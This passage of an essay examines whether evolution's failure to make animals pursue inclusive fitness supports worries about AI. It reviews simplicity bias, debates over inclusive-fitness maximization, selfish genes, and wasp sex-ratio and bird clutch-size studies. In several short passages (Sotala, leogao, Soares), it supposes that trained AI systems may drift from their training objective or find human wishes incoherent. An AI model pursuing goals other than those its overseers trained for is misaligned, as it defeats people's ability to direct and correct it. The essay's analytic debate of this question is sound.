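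Johnston and colleagues then tested whether the bias persists under selection. They simulated the evolution of square tiles that stick together into larger shapes, with genomes that specify which edges attach to each other. The 13,079,255 possible shapes made of 16 tiles were the fittest and all equally fit, so selection did not favor any of them over the others. The 17 most symmetric shapes make up about a millionth of that total, but they accounted for about 30% of the shapes that took over the simulated populations.

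They found a similar preference for simple, symmetric structures among 34,287 real protein complexes. In RNA chains of 30 letters, a fold's frequency in a database of natural molecules correlated at 0.71 with its frequency among random sequences. In a model of cell division in yeast, the natural pattern of chemical activity was the simplest and most common of all those that random settings produced. They also argue that a strong enough bias can outweigh differences in fitness, because a fitter variant can't spread if it never appears.

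The bias also appears in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, which are branching figures that a computer draws from nine genes. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* counts about ten million figures from some 50 million genotypes. Some simple figures have around 100,000 genotypes each, while about nine million figures have only two. No figure is both complex and common. Yet most of the figures Dawkins discusses in his book are complex, so someone who keeps selecting for a rare result may still be able to reach it.

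Animals evolve from other animals, so it also matters how much new information a change requires. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, test a version of the bound for the probability that a single mutation turns phenotype x into phenotype y. This bound depends on the complexity of y given x, which is the extra information needed to describe y once x is known. If x is abb, for example, then abbabbabb is easy to describe as x three times. So even a complex y can be likely if it closely resembles x.

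They ran three increasingly strict tests on five simulated systems. They first checked whether y becomes less likely as more information is needed to get from x to y, then whether the ceiling falls in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, and finally whether the theory predicts the slope of that line. The table gives the share of starting genotypes that passed each test, and the last two columns count only those that passed the previous test.

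| System | Less likely when more complex | Straight ceiling | Correct slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rhythm | 99% | 99% | 14% |
| Random matrix | 89% | 52% | 67% |
| Seal teeth, complexity by number of cusps | 92% | 100% | 91% |
| Seal teeth, complexity by surface detail | 92% | 84% | 66% |
| Self-assembling tiles | 53% | 52% | 6% |
| Simplified protein chains | 49% | 47% | 95% |

The result for teeth is the most encouraging, because the model simulates how cells grow and fold into a realistic organ. The result for protein chains is the weakest, because the researchers saw no clear trend in the plots and put little trust in the good slope score. The theory is much better at predicting which of two changes is more likely than at predicting the actual probabilities. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), a recent review, lists an exponential bias towards simple phenotypes among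 the properties that many genotype–phenotype maps share.

### Shapes, molecules and goals

None of these experiments measured a goal. Dingle and colleagues restrict their 2025 study to shapes and patterns that can be written as a string and compressed. They leave out eye colour and height because compression gives no meaningful complexity for them, and it is even less clear how to compress a gull's urge to brood. Many behavioural tendencies also depend on many genes, and Johnston and colleagues say their argument may fail for such traits, which mutations can push in every direction about equally.

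Selection can also work against the bias. Mutations are more likely to simplify mammals' teeth than to make them more complex, but teeth have become more complex in most mammal groups. In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) treat the effect of simplicity bias on brain evolution as an open question and agree that brain asymmetry can be useful.

Still, the derivation of the bound is not specific to shapes. *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (2022) applies the bound to evolving computer programs that turn several yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer, as a rule like "brood it if it is round and speckled" does. It measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. Neural networks also tend to favour simple functions, which *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino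 and colleagues, 2026) calls well documented.

If the bias extends to drives, it probably makes fitness harder to instill. The relevant length would be the extra information needed to give an existing animal the new drive. A stronger liking for sweetness takes a small change to existing circuits, whereas the pursuit of inclusive fitness takes all the machinery for recognizing kin and imagining alternatives. Mutation would produce the liking for sweetness far more often, and selection would keep it as long as sweet food helped animals survive.

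Dingle's preprint contains one example that is a strategy rather than a shape. The political scientist Robert Axelrod held a tournament in which computer programs played a repeated game. Each player chose every round whether to cooperate, and the program with the most points won the tournament. The winner, Tit-for-Tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Dingle cites it as a case in which the fittest strategy is also very simple. But the program never refers to points, and a version that chose its moves to maximize them would have had to be longer.

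## Checking whether selection has a single objective

The argument from evolution also assumes that natural selection optimized our ancestors only for inclusive fitness. This would be false if selection doesn't maximize inclusive fitness, or if it pushes different genes in the same body towards different ends.

### Grafen's case for maximization

Hamilton showed mathematically which gene variants become more common. Concluding that organisms will look as if they were maximizing something requires a further argument. The biologist Alan Grafen made the best-known argument for this in a series of papers, including a 2006 paper on the optimization of inclusive fitness.

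Grafen modelled how selection changes the frequencies of gene variants and, separately, an individual that chooses whichever available behaviour gives it the highest inclusive fitness. He then proved links between the two models. Every individual is doing the best it can if and only if selection is changing no frequencies and no available variant could spread. If some individuals do better than others, variants associated with higher inclusive fitness become more common.

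These links connect the equilibria of selection to the best available behaviour, but they do not show that a population ever reaches one. The necessary mutations may not arise, or the environment may change first. Birch therefore doubts that organisms generally come close to maximising inclusive fitness, though he accepts that it can be the standard for whether a small change counts as an improvement. He thinks only observation can settle how often organisms come close to the maximum.

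He illustrates the first claim with a social strategy that evolves in stages. Selection first improves what the animal does for itself, then makes it give more help to relatives, and finally lets it give that help with less loss to itself. The animal's inclusive fitness rises at every stage, but its own number of offspring falls during the middle one, so offspring number can't be the objective throughout.

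### The attack of 2010 and the replies

In *The Evolution of Eusociality*, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) tried to overturn inclusive fitness theory as a whole. Eusociality is the way of life of ants, termites and some bees, in which workers give up reproduction to raise the offspring of others. Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita are mathematical biologists. E. O. Wilson was an authority on ants and had once been one of the theory's main proponents (Woodford, 2019, *Evaluating inclusive fitness*).

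They argued that biologists could do without the inclusive fitness calculation, because it works only under restrictive assumptions and, when it does work, gives the same answer as an ordinary model of selection. Nowak told The New York Times (2010) that the calculation was "precisely like an ancient epicycle", one of the extra circles that astronomers once added to planetary orbits to make them match observations.

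Several critical replies followed in 2011, one with 137 signatories. They argued that inclusive fitness is as general as the genetic theory of natural selection and that it had produced decades of successful predictions.

Birch thinks that each side is right about a different version of the theory. In the fully general version of Hamilton's rule, b and c are statistical quantities that researchers fit to the population after the fact. This version holds for practically any population because it describes the same change twice, once as a total and once broken into parts. Birch compares it to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if they win more than 269 electoral votes. The breakdown by state can be informative, but the statement doesn't predict the winner. Because the general rule holds whatever happens, it can't show that organisms will come to look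 like maximizers.

Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, accused defenders of inclusive fitness theory of dubious mathematics. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, set the mathematics aside, asked whether the 2010 model changes our understanding of insects, and concluded that it neither refutes the older theory nor adds an insight. The model's supporters had stressed that if relatedness is high and constant, other factors decide which species become eusocial. Queller and colleagues replied that this is obvious from Hamilton's rule, since only benefit (b) and cost (c) can vary once relatedness (r) is fixed.

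### When effects do not add up

The version of inclusive fitness that matters for the argument from evolution is a property of an individual, which the individual could in principle maximize. This version requires additivity, meaning that each animal's number of offspring is a sum of separate contributions, each attributable to one animal's behaviour.

An invented example shows how additivity can fail. Suppose a rare variant makes its carriers help a full sibling. The helper loses 1 offspring and the sibling gains 1.5. Since rb is only 0.75, less than the 1 lost, the variant should decline. But suppose that when both siblings help, each gains 1 more offspring. This bonus requires two helpers, so we cannot credit it to either one alone. A carrier always loses 1 offspring by helping. Half the time its sibling also carries the variant, and the carrier gains 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. The average change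 is −1 + 1.25 = +0.25, so the variant spreads.

Hamilton's rule works again if the variant has only a small effect. Suppose carriers help 1% of the time. The cost and the ordinary benefit shrink to a hundredth of what they were, but two carriers both help only once in 10,000 encounters, so the bonus shrinks to a ten-thousandth. The average change is

0.01 × (−0.25) + 0.5 × 0.0001 = −0.00245

and the variant declines, as the rule predicts. Biologists call this condition weak selection, in the specific sense that a new variant differs only slightly from the existing one.

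Grafen himself wrote that additivity "is not in general a realistic assumption". Samir Okasha and Johannes Martens analysed two-player games in 2016 and found that selection does not always favor maximizing one's inclusive fitness when payoffs are not additive. Laurent Lehmann and François Rousset gave the most general treatment in 2020 and found that an individual's inclusive fitness normally depends on events in earlier generations, which the individual can't control. Under weak selection, this dependence becomes negligible, and each individual appears to maximize its own inclusive fitness, provided that the others do the same.

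Whether weak selection is a reasonable assumption depends on how evolution builds complicated things. Hamilton followed the statistician R. A. Fisher in believing that evolution proceeds by small steps. Fisher compared a mutation to a random turn of a microscope's focusing knob. A tiny turn has an even chance of improving the focus, but a large one will probably overshoot. According to Birch, later work by the geneticist H. Allen Orr partly supports Fisher. In Orr's account, the first steps towards an optimum can be large, but steps get smaller as the population gets closer. If so, inclusive fitness works best as a guide to the later refinement of a trait.

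In the latest challenge, Lutz Fromhage and his colleagues claimed that inclusive fitness can't explain termite queens. On a strict reading, a queen's offspring are credited to her workers, so her own inclusive fitness is zero and selection should never favour becoming a queen. Wild and West answer that this is an accounting mistake and that the calculation should compare the two roles. Suppose a queen with one worker produces f offspring. If the two swapped roles, the queen would lose f offspring and gain only r × f through the worker, so she does better as a queen whenever r is below 1.

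### How selection can lower average fitness

Even if every individual maximizes its inclusive fitness, the population's average fitness can fall. Kaj Sotala's *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* gives an example from a biology textbook. In a population of fruiting bushes, some plants evolve a trunk. These plants shade their neighbours and get more light, but growing wood uses energy that could have gone into fruit.

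The following invented numbers show how this works. Let x be the share of trees in the population, and suppose that each type leaves this many seedlings:

- a tree leaves 12 − 6x
- a bush leaves 10 − 8x

A tree always leaves more than a bush, by 2 + 2x, so trees take over. The population average is

x(12 − 6x) + (1 − x)(10 − 8x) = 10 − 6x + 2x²

When all the plants are bushes, they average 10 seedlings each. The average falls to 7.5 when half are trees and to 6 when all are. Selection favoured trees at every step and reduced the average by 40%.

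Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection because a type's success depends on how common each type is. If the neighbours are unrelated, each plant maximizes its inclusive fitness by growing a trunk, whatever the others do. Saying that selection maximizes inclusive fitness therefore means that each individual does as well as it can given what the others do, which need not raise any total or average.

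Some frequency-dependent systems never settle. Sotala describes bacteria that make a toxin along with its antidote. These bacteria kill their competitors until every survivor is immune. Making the toxin then wastes energy, so strains that don't make it take over. The antidote is then useless too and disappears. The population is vulnerable again, so the toxin becomes worth making and the cycle starts over.

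### Whether fitness is the target or a measure

Sotala concludes from such cases that selection optimizes for particular traits rather than for fitness. In his view, these traits change with conditions, and fitness measures how strongly selection favours them.

Sotala gives the example of a breeder who selects moths for a light colour. The breeder starts with 100 moths and lets 80 of them breed, including all of the lightest. If each breeding moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs, the variant for lightness goes from 120 copies to 5,400, so its fitness is 45. The variant for darkness goes from 80 copies to 2,600, so its fitness is 32.5. The breeder has selected for lightness, and the two fitness values measure how strongly. As with the farmer who breeds cows for milk, we wouldn't normally call this optimizing for fitness. Sotala points out that the calculation would be the same if birds did the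 selecting.

This matters for AI because engineers who train a system to classify pictures keep the same criterion throughout. If selection kept changing its criterion, our failure to pursue fitness is weak evidence about what happens when the criterion stays fixed.

In the comments, leogao accepts most of Sotala's biology but thinks the analogy still holds. The traits that selection favours aren't random. Dark moths did well in polluted English cities because birds found them harder to see, and light moths did well again once the air was cleaner. A breeder chooses a colour and then breeds moths for it, whereas in nature the favoured colour depends on what helps moths survive and reproduce in their surroundings. leogao adds that some AI training also rewards different behaviour at different times. A system that learns Go by playing against other versions of itself may benefit from a tactic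 only until its opponents learn to defend against it.

Sotala replies that such a system is still rewarded for winning, whereas selection on the bacteria first favors the toxin and then works against it. This difference isn't convincing, because the bacteria are always selected for leaving more descendants than their rivals, just as the Go player is always rewarded for winning, and the toxin resembles a tactic that stops working.

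The disagreement is partly about the level at which to describe selection's target, which affects how long the description is. The target is constant and short to describe at the level of survival and reproduction, at least in a biologist's language. At the level of traits, the description is a long list of colours, toxins and appetites, with the conditions under which each is advantageous. Both descriptions fit the same history. A critic who prefers the list can fairly say that selection didn't miss a simple target, but must then accept that it never had one.

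Sotala eventually distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the argument from evolution. He accepts the weak form, which claims that a drive keeps operating when conditions change, even if it no longer has the effects that made selection favour it. The strong form claims that evolution gives us reason to expect AI systems to depart from their training objective so far that it becomes unrecognizable. He thinks the strong form requires selection to have had one coherent target. leogao replies that the weak form is enough to support the worry about AI.

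### Traits and molecules

Even a constant criterion can be ambiguous. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) objects to the common claim that selection favours organisms that make copies of their DNA, because the word "gene" has two meanings. A molecular gene is a stretch of DNA, while a Mendelian gene is a unit of heredity that makes offspring resemble their parents. The essay argues that selection acts on Mendelian genes.

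If selection favored having more DNA molecules, an animal could do very well by duplicating its genome a few extra times in every cell, which would take almost no extra resources. Animals don't do this, and human red blood cells even get rid of their nucleus, and with it their DNA. Extra DNA molecules inside a body don't lead to more offspring that inherit its traits, so they don't increase fitness.

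Some stretches of DNA spread by copying themselves within a genome, as the essay acknowledges in a footnote. The correction seems right for ordinary genes, and it matches Hamilton's mathematics, which tracks how common a variant is among the members of a population.

The correction weakens one way of showing that people don't care about fitness. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares, writing as So8res (2022), asks whether parents care that their children have genomes, and whether they would object if the children moved to silicon. A parent who wouldn't object is indifferent to fitness if it means the spread of DNA, but may still want something close to fitness if it means the spread of heritable traits.

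A commenter on that essay, TurnTrout, points out that we can't tell from our evolutionary history which of these was the objective. Until now, every child that inherited its parents' traits did so through DNA, so "spread your DNA to new individuals" and "spread your heritable pattern" would have given the same result. Soares likewise grants that evolution isn't coherent enough to count as wanting one rather than the other. He doesn't think this helps anyone who hopes AI systems will respect our wishes, since an AI might find our wishes just as incoherent.

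### Genes with different routes to the next generation

So far, we have treated an individual as having one inclusive fitness. This works only if all its genes have the same chance of reaching its offspring and relatives. Most genes in sexually reproducing animals and plants meet this condition, because each parent passes on one of its two copies at random. Some genes are inherited differently, and selection can then favour genes with opposite effects in the same body. Biologists call this intragenomic conflict.

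**The mouse t haplotype** is a block of genes on chromosome 17 that mice inherit as a unit. In a male with one copy, half the developing sperm carry it. Some of its genes make proteins that impair how all his sperm swim, but another gene protects only the sperm that carry the block, so he typically passes it to 90% or more of his offspring. Females pass it to the usual 50%. Depending on the version, having two copies kills the embryo or makes males sterile. If both parents carry one copy of a lethal version, about 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of their embryos die, compared with 25% if both parents passed it on half the time.

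In **cytoplasmic male sterility**, which occurs in many flowering plants, some mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making working pollen, which frees resources for seeds. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have their own small genome. In most of these plants, that genome passes through the seed and never through pollen.

Suppose an ordinary plant makes 100 seeds and fathers another 100 on its neighbours, while a plant without pollen makes 130 seeds and fathers none. Losing pollen raises the mitochondria's copies in the next generation from 100 to 130. A gene in the nucleus has a 50% chance of entering each seed, so its average falls from 100 copies to 65. Selection on the mitochondria therefore favours the loss of pollen, and selection on the nucleus opposes it.

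**The paternal-sex-ratio chromosome**, or PSR, is a small extra chromosome in the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*. In these wasps, fertilized eggs normally become daughters and unfertilized eggs become sons. PSR travels in sperm and, soon after fertilization, causes the father's other chromosomes to clump together and disappear. The egg, left with the mother's chromosomes and PSR, develops into a son who carries PSR in his own sperm.

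PSR reaches nearly all the eggs a carrier fertilizes. If his mate lays 100 eggs and he fertilizes 80, she has about 80 sons with PSR instead of 80 daughters. PSR does no visible harm to the male's body, but none of his ordinary genes reach the next generation.

**Igf2 and Igf2r** are genes that affect growth before birth. Igf2 makes a growth factor, and Igf2r makes a receptor that removes it. Both have fair transmission, but mouse embryos use only the father's copy of Igf2 and only the mother's copy of Igf2r, a pattern called imprinting.

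The usual explanation relies on relatedness. If a female has her next litter with a different male, a gene that a pup got from its mother has a one-half chance of being in each of the later pups, while a gene from its father has no chance. The one-quarter relatedness of half-siblings is the average of these two values and applies to neither gene. Suppose that by taking more food from its mother, a pup would gain the equivalent of 1 future offspring and its later half-siblings would lose 3. For a gene from the father, the loss counts as 0, so selection favours taking the food. For a gene from the mother, the loss counts as 1.5, so selection opposes it. With the average relatedness, the loss would count as 0.75, which would favour taking the food.

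Mouse pups that inherit a broken Igf2 from their father are born at about 60% of normal weight, while a broken copy from the mother has little effect. Pups that inherit a broken Igf2r from their mother are about 25–30% heavier than normal and usually die around birth. In a normal pup, the large effects of the two genes roughly balance.

### The parliament of genes

If conflicts like these were common and severe, it would be hard to say that organisms have one objective. The biologist Egbert Leigh argued in 1971 that the rest of the genome usually prevents this. A gene that spreads by harming the body also harms nearly all the body's other genes, so selection favours any of them that suppress that gene. These other genes are so numerous that a suppressor is likely to arise among them. Leigh compared the genome to a "parliament of genes" in which the majority outvotes a small "cabal".

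Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. Their model has a "distorter", a gene that changes some trait of the body in a way that helps its own transmission. An individual with one copy passes it to a fraction (1 + t)/2 of its offspring instead of one half. The change in the trait reduces the individual's number of offspring by a fraction c. The distorter spreads if

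c < t(1 − c)

If t = 0.5 and c = 0.2, a carrier has 20% fewer offspring and passes the gene to 75% of them. Since 0.2 is less than 0.4, the gene spreads until everyone has two copies. It then loses its advantage because no other version of the gene remains, but everyone still has 20% fewer offspring.

A suppressor elsewhere in the genome can switch the distorter off, but reduces the individual's fitness by s. Scott and West show that the suppressor spreads if s is less than c. While it is rare, its numbers relative to the rest of the population grow by a factor of (1 − s)/(1 − c) each generation. If s is 0.01, this is 0.99/0.8, or about 24% growth. Once the suppressor is common, the distorter loses its advantage and disappears. A distorter that reduces the individual's fitness by only 0.5% would escape this suppressor, but would do little harm.

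Weak distorters also tend to become stronger, because versions that change the trait more are often transmitted more. This continues until selection favors suppressing them. Scott and West conclude that most distorters end up either trivial or suppressed.

New distorters keep appearing, and each does damage until a suppressor arises. If θ is the fraction of the genome that gains from a certain distortion, and mutations produce distorters and suppressors at the same rate per gene, the average distortion over time is roughly

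k × θ / (1 − θ)

where k is the distortion when nothing suppresses it. The X chromosomes and mitochondria of a human female make up about 4% of her genes, and both gain from extra daughters. The formula gives an average of about 4% of the full distortion. For the Y chromosome of a fruit fly, θ is about 0.001 and the average is about a tenth of one per cent. The size of the genome and the overall mutation rate cancel out.

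Real organisms provide evidence for this. In most species with an X chromosome that kills sperm carrying a Y, researchers have found genes on other chromosomes that suppress it. Crossing fruit fly species can produce very skewed sex ratios, because it separates hidden distorters from the genes that had silenced them. In plants, many nuclear genes restore pollen production that mitochondrial genes had shut down.

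### Where suppression is incomplete

Scott and West's model leaves out selfish genes that gain by killing rival sperm rather than by changing a trait of the body, such as the fruit fly gene complex Segregation Distorter. Any harm such a gene does to the body is bad for the gene too, so selection on every gene favours reducing that harm. The t haplotype also works by disabling rival sperm, so their result doesn't imply that it should have disappeared.

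Suppressors can also evolve against sperm killers. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 90 strains of fruit fly and argue that widespread suppressors keep the Segregation Distorter gene complex in check. But *Ancient gene drives* describes selfish genes that have neither taken over nor disappeared, and that may have persisted at stable frequencies for hundreds of thousands of years.

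A suppressor may also be selfish. In yeast, the gene *wtf13* makes a poison that kills spores that lack its antidote. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* describes a second gene variant that protects only the spores that inherit it, so it benefits when the other spores die. The common interest here is weaker than in Leigh's parliament, even if the yeast as a whole benefits.

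### How much of the single objective survives

The claim that selection optimized our ancestors for inclusive fitness alone is not strictly true, but it is a good approximation for traits that evolved in small steps and depend on genes with fair inheritance. These traits probably include most of those that shape an animal's appetites and attachments, because most genes have fair inheritance.

The exceptions add little to the length of the objective. A biologist can apply the same short criterion to every gene, whether it becomes more common, and use the same formula with a different r for each route of inheritance. A program that tracks a mitochondrial gene through the mother's line needs only a few more lines than one that tracks ordinary genes. But no single goal for the organism would satisfy the criterion for all its genes at once. For example, no amount of pollen is best for both a plant's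 mitochondrial genes and its nuclear genes.

Intragenomic conflict also can't explain the usual examples of humans failing to pursue fitness. Nobody thinks we like sugar because of a selfish chromosome, and nearly all of a hungry animal's genes would benefit if it pursued fitness more accurately. Even if inheritance were perfectly fair and selection didn't depend on frequency, a squirrel would still hoard nuts without knowing why. The lack of a perfectly unified objective is therefore a reason to word the argument more carefully, but a poor explanation of why animals don't want what selection favours.

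## Measuring how closely animals track fitness

According to the argument from evolution, animals' behaviour departs from the objective that natural selection optimised for. Biologists can measure how far it departs when they can calculate how a decision affects fitness. They work out which behaviour would leave the most descendants in a given situation, then record what animals in that situation do. Behaviour tracks fitness if it changes with conditions as the calculation predicts.

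Most of the precise tests concern the sex ratio, the share of sons among a mother's offspring. Shuker, Pen and colleagues (2005) point out in *Sex Ratios under Asymmetrical Local Mate Competition* that the fitness effects of having a son or a daughter are often simple enough for theory to predict a specific number.

### Equal investment in sons and daughters

Darwin came close to explaining why most species have about as many males as females, but the standard explanation is R. A. Fisher's, from 1930. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have as many offspring in total as the females. If 50 males and 100 females produce 300 young, the average male has six and the average female has three. A mother of sons then gets twice as many grandchildren per child as a mother of daughters. Genetic variants that make mothers more likely to have sons therefore spread,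 males become more common, and the advantage of having sons disappears once the numbers are equal.

When rearing a son takes as much food as rearing two daughters, a son is worth having only if he will have twice as many offspring as a daughter. This happens when there are half as many males as females. In general, selection leads mothers as a group to put equal resources into the two sexes.

Fisher's prediction of an equal sex ratio is a poor test of how closely animals track fitness. Once the population is balanced, a mother of five sons will have, on average, as many grandchildren as a mother of five daughters, so the theory predicts little about any one mother's sex ratio. Birds and mammals would also produce close to equal numbers of sons and daughters by chance, because inheriting sex chromosomes is much like a coin toss. A better test would use a case where the best sex ratio is far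 from one half and changes with something researchers can control.

### Competition between brothers

Fisher assumed that males compete for mates across the whole population. In 1967, Hamilton considered species in which a few mothers lay their eggs in one place, the young mate there, and only the mated daughters leave. Brothers then compete for the same females, which biologists call local mate competition. A mother who lays her eggs alone gains nothing from extra sons, because they could mate only with her daughters.

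Suppose that n mothers lay equal numbers of eggs on a patch. One mother has a share x of sons and each of the others has a share y. We can score her by the mated females who leave the patch, counting one for each of her daughters and one for each female who mated with one of her sons. Her score per egg is

w = (1 − x) + [x / (x + (n − 1)y)] × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − y)]

The first term is the number of her daughters. The first square bracket is the fraction of males on the patch that are her sons, and the second is the total number of females there.

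We want a value of y at which no mother would do better by being different. At that value, a small change in x away from y neither raises nor lowers w, so the slope is zero:

−1 − 1/n + (n − 1)(1 − y)/(ny) = 0

Turning a daughter into a son costs the mother that daughter (−1) and removes a female her sons might have mated with (−1/n), but it gives her sons a larger share of the matings. Solving for y gives Hamilton's result:

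y = (n − 1)/(2n)

With two mothers, the best share of sons is one quarter. If each lays 20 eggs and one has 5 sons and 15 daughters, the other scores 15 + ½ × 30 = 30 by doing the same. She would score 10 + ⅔ × 25, or about 26.7, with 10 sons and 10 daughters, and about 27.4 with only 2 sons.

Most of the species that biologists use for these tests are wasps, in which unfertilized eggs become sons. A son gets all his genes from his mother, whoever she mated with. A daughter also has a father, and if he is the mother's brother, he shares many of her genes. Inbreeding therefore makes a mother more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons, which favours daughters further. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, give the correction as a factor of (1 + F)/(1 + 2F), where F measures inbreeding. If every patch has n mothers,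 F is 1/(4n − 3) and the best share becomes

(n − 1)(2n − 1) / (n(4n − 1))

The table compares both formulas with the typical shares of sons in pollinating fig wasps reported in *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps*.

| Mothers on the patch | Without the correction | With the correction | Typical fig wasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | about 0.10 |
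| 2 | 0.25 | 0.214 | about 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.35 | about 0.40 |

The prediction that a single mother should have no sons comes from assuming that all females get mated however few males there are. In practice, she should have just enough sons to mate with her daughters.

### Two kinds of wasp against the predictions

*Nasonia vitripennis*, the wasp that carries the PSR chromosome, lays its eggs in fly pupae. The males can't fly, so they stay and compete for the emerging females. *Genetic Variation for the Sex Ratio in Nasonia vitripennis* (Parker and Orzack, 1985) reports that females laying alone had 10–20% sons. The share of sons rises when several females lay together, as Hamilton's theory predicts.

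John Werren published a more demanding test in 1980, using females that laid eggs in a pupa where another female had already laid. Suppose the first female left 3 sons and 27 daughters. By the scoring above, a second female who adds only three eggs should make them all sons, because they will be half the males and should get about half of the 27 matings. If she adds 30 eggs, she does best with six or seven sons. Werren found that second females with relatively small clutches laid mostly sons, and that the share of sons fell as clutches grew, close to the predicted curve.

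Shuker and colleagues predicted how female wasps should adjust their sex ratios when they lay eggs in two neighbouring pupae that hatch at different times. The first female's sons hatch early and stay to compete for the second female's daughters. If the second female uses both pupae, she should put her sons mainly in the one that hatches first, where they can reach more females, and her daughters in the other. The wasps shifted their sex ratios in the predicted directions. This is stronger evidence than another fit to Hamilton's curve because the researchers made the prediction before testing it.

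However, not every *Nasonia* female can be at the optimum. Orzack, Parker and Gladstone (1991), in *The Comparative Biology of Genetic Variation for Conditional Sex Ratio Behavior*, compared 12 strains from one wild population in groups of 1 to 16 females and found that the strains produced different sex ratios at every group size. Parker and Orzack had already shown that the trait can evolve quickly. Their selective breeding cut the share of daughters among lone females' offspring from 80–90% to 50–55% in 13 to 15 generations.

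Fig wasps are convenient to study because a mother crawls into a fig, lays her eggs and often dies there, so researchers can count the bodies to estimate how many mothers laid eggs in it. The offspring mate inside the fig before the daughters fly off. In the 1980s, Allen Herre used fig wasps in Panama to test how inbreeding and the number of mothers affect the sex ratio. A wasp can't know how inbred her own generation is, so he assumed that selection responds to the average for the species. In an outbred species, two mothers in one fig should each have 25% sons. If most figs contain only one mother, so that the inbreeding coefficient is about 0.6, the best share of sons for two mothers falls to about 18%. Herre found that more inbred species did have a higher proportion of daughters for a given number of mothers.

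Greeff and Kjellberg compared 36 data sets on 25 fig wasp species with Herre's version of the formula. The share of sons nearly always rose with a second mother, as predicted, and fell in only 2 of 33 data sets. The wasps matched the predicted values less closely. Their share of sons was on average 0.015 below the prediction with two mothers and 0.043 below it with three. Of the 20 species with data on three mothers, 17 were below the prediction. The rounded typical values in the table are slightly above the curve instead, but the species-by-species comparison is more reliable.

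Biologists disagree about how impressive this is. Reviewers including Herre called the wasps' adaptation "wonderful", while Greeff and Kjellberg think people have exaggerated the fit. They object partly that most studies average over all the mothers in a fig. If one mother has 5% sons and the other 38%, the average of 21.5% is close to the predicted ratio even though neither mother is. The shortage of sons can also have causes other than how many the mothers lay. In one species, about 23% of male larvae die but less than 7% of females, so a count of adults understates how many sons the mothers laid.

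A small error in the sex ratio reduces fitness very little. For a fig wasp species that averages two mothers per fig, Greeff and Kjellberg calculate that a lone mother who has 10% sons instead of 50% gains 80% in fitness. But if two mothers each lay 210 eggs and the best number of sons is 45, anything from 42 to 48 gives at least 99.9% of the maximum fitness. Selection is therefore strong when a wasp is far from the optimum and very weak when she is close. Most of the gain also comes simply from having few sons, which a fixed bias toward daughters would achieve without facultative adjustment, in which an individual changes its behaviour to suit present conditions.

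### Sex ratios in birds and mammals

A striking result in birds comes from the Seychelles warbler, a small songbird that usually lays a single egg. Grown offspring, more often daughters, may stay on their parents' territory and help rear later chicks. Helpers are useful where insects are plentiful, but where food is scarce they eat more than they contribute. Parents on poor territories should therefore have sons, who are more likely to leave, and parents on rich ones should have daughters.

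Jan Komdeur and his colleagues reported in 1997 that pairs of Seychelles warblers without helpers had 77% sons on poor territories and 13% on rich ones. Pairs that the researchers moved from poor territories to rich ones switched from mostly sons to mostly daughters. On rich territories, pairs that already had two helpers had mostly sons, as expected if a third helper, usually a daughter, would do the pair more harm than good.

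Few other results in birds and mammals are this strong. A 2004 meta-analysis of bird studies by John Ewen and colleagues found little sign that birds can generally adjust the sex ratio of their offspring, although a correction two years later softened that conclusion. In hoofed mammals, a strong son can father many young, so a mother in good condition should favour sons. Ben Sheldon and Stuart West pooled the studies in 2004 and found a real but weak tendency for mothers to do so.

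Publication bias makes it hard to interpret studies of whether animals adjust the sex ratio of their offspring. Suppose that every birth is a fair coin toss and a researcher records 20 of them. The chance that at least 14 are of the same sex is about one in nine. With 200 births, a skew that large would almost never occur. If researchers publish the skewed results and not the rest, the journals will contain many small studies that seem to show adjustment. Gillian Brown and Joan Silk found this pattern in 2002 in studies of whether high-ranking female primates produce more offspring of one sex. The extreme ratios came from small samples, and the ratios in larger samples were close to even.

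The contrast with wasps is unsurprising, because a wasp chooses the sex of an egg by releasing or withholding sperm, and she can often detect the conditions her offspring will face. A deer lacks such direct control over her offspring's sex, and how well her son will compete depends on events years away.

### How many eggs to lay

Clutch size, studied mainly in birds, offers a second test. David Lack proposed in the 1940s that birds lay the number of eggs that gives them the most surviving young. More eggs mean more chicks, but each gets less food. If a chick's chance of survival in a brood of b is 1 − 0.1b, for example, the average number of survivors is b(1 − 0.1b), which is highest at five eggs, where it equals 2.5.

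Comparing birds that lay different numbers of eggs is misleading, because a healthy bird on a good territory can lay more and still do better. Researchers therefore move chicks between nests. In 1988, Richard Pettifor and colleagues reported on great tits near Oxford whose broods had been made larger or smaller this way. Pairs tended to have the most surviving young when they raised the number they had laid, so each pair seemed to have chosen a number that suited its circumstances.

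In many other experiments, parents raised more chicks than the number of eggs they had laid, which suggests that they lay too few. But counting chicks can overstate the benefit of a larger brood, because the chicks may be in worse condition. In a study of captive birds, *Elevated reproduction does not affect telomere dynamics and oxidative stress*, enlarged broods had a median of six young after 65 days, compared with four in ordinary broods, but the chicks in enlarged broods were lighter, even after they became independent. Tree swallow chicks in enlarged broods grew more slowly and were less likely to leave the nest alive, according to *The environmental and genetic determinants of chick telomere length in Tree Swallows*.

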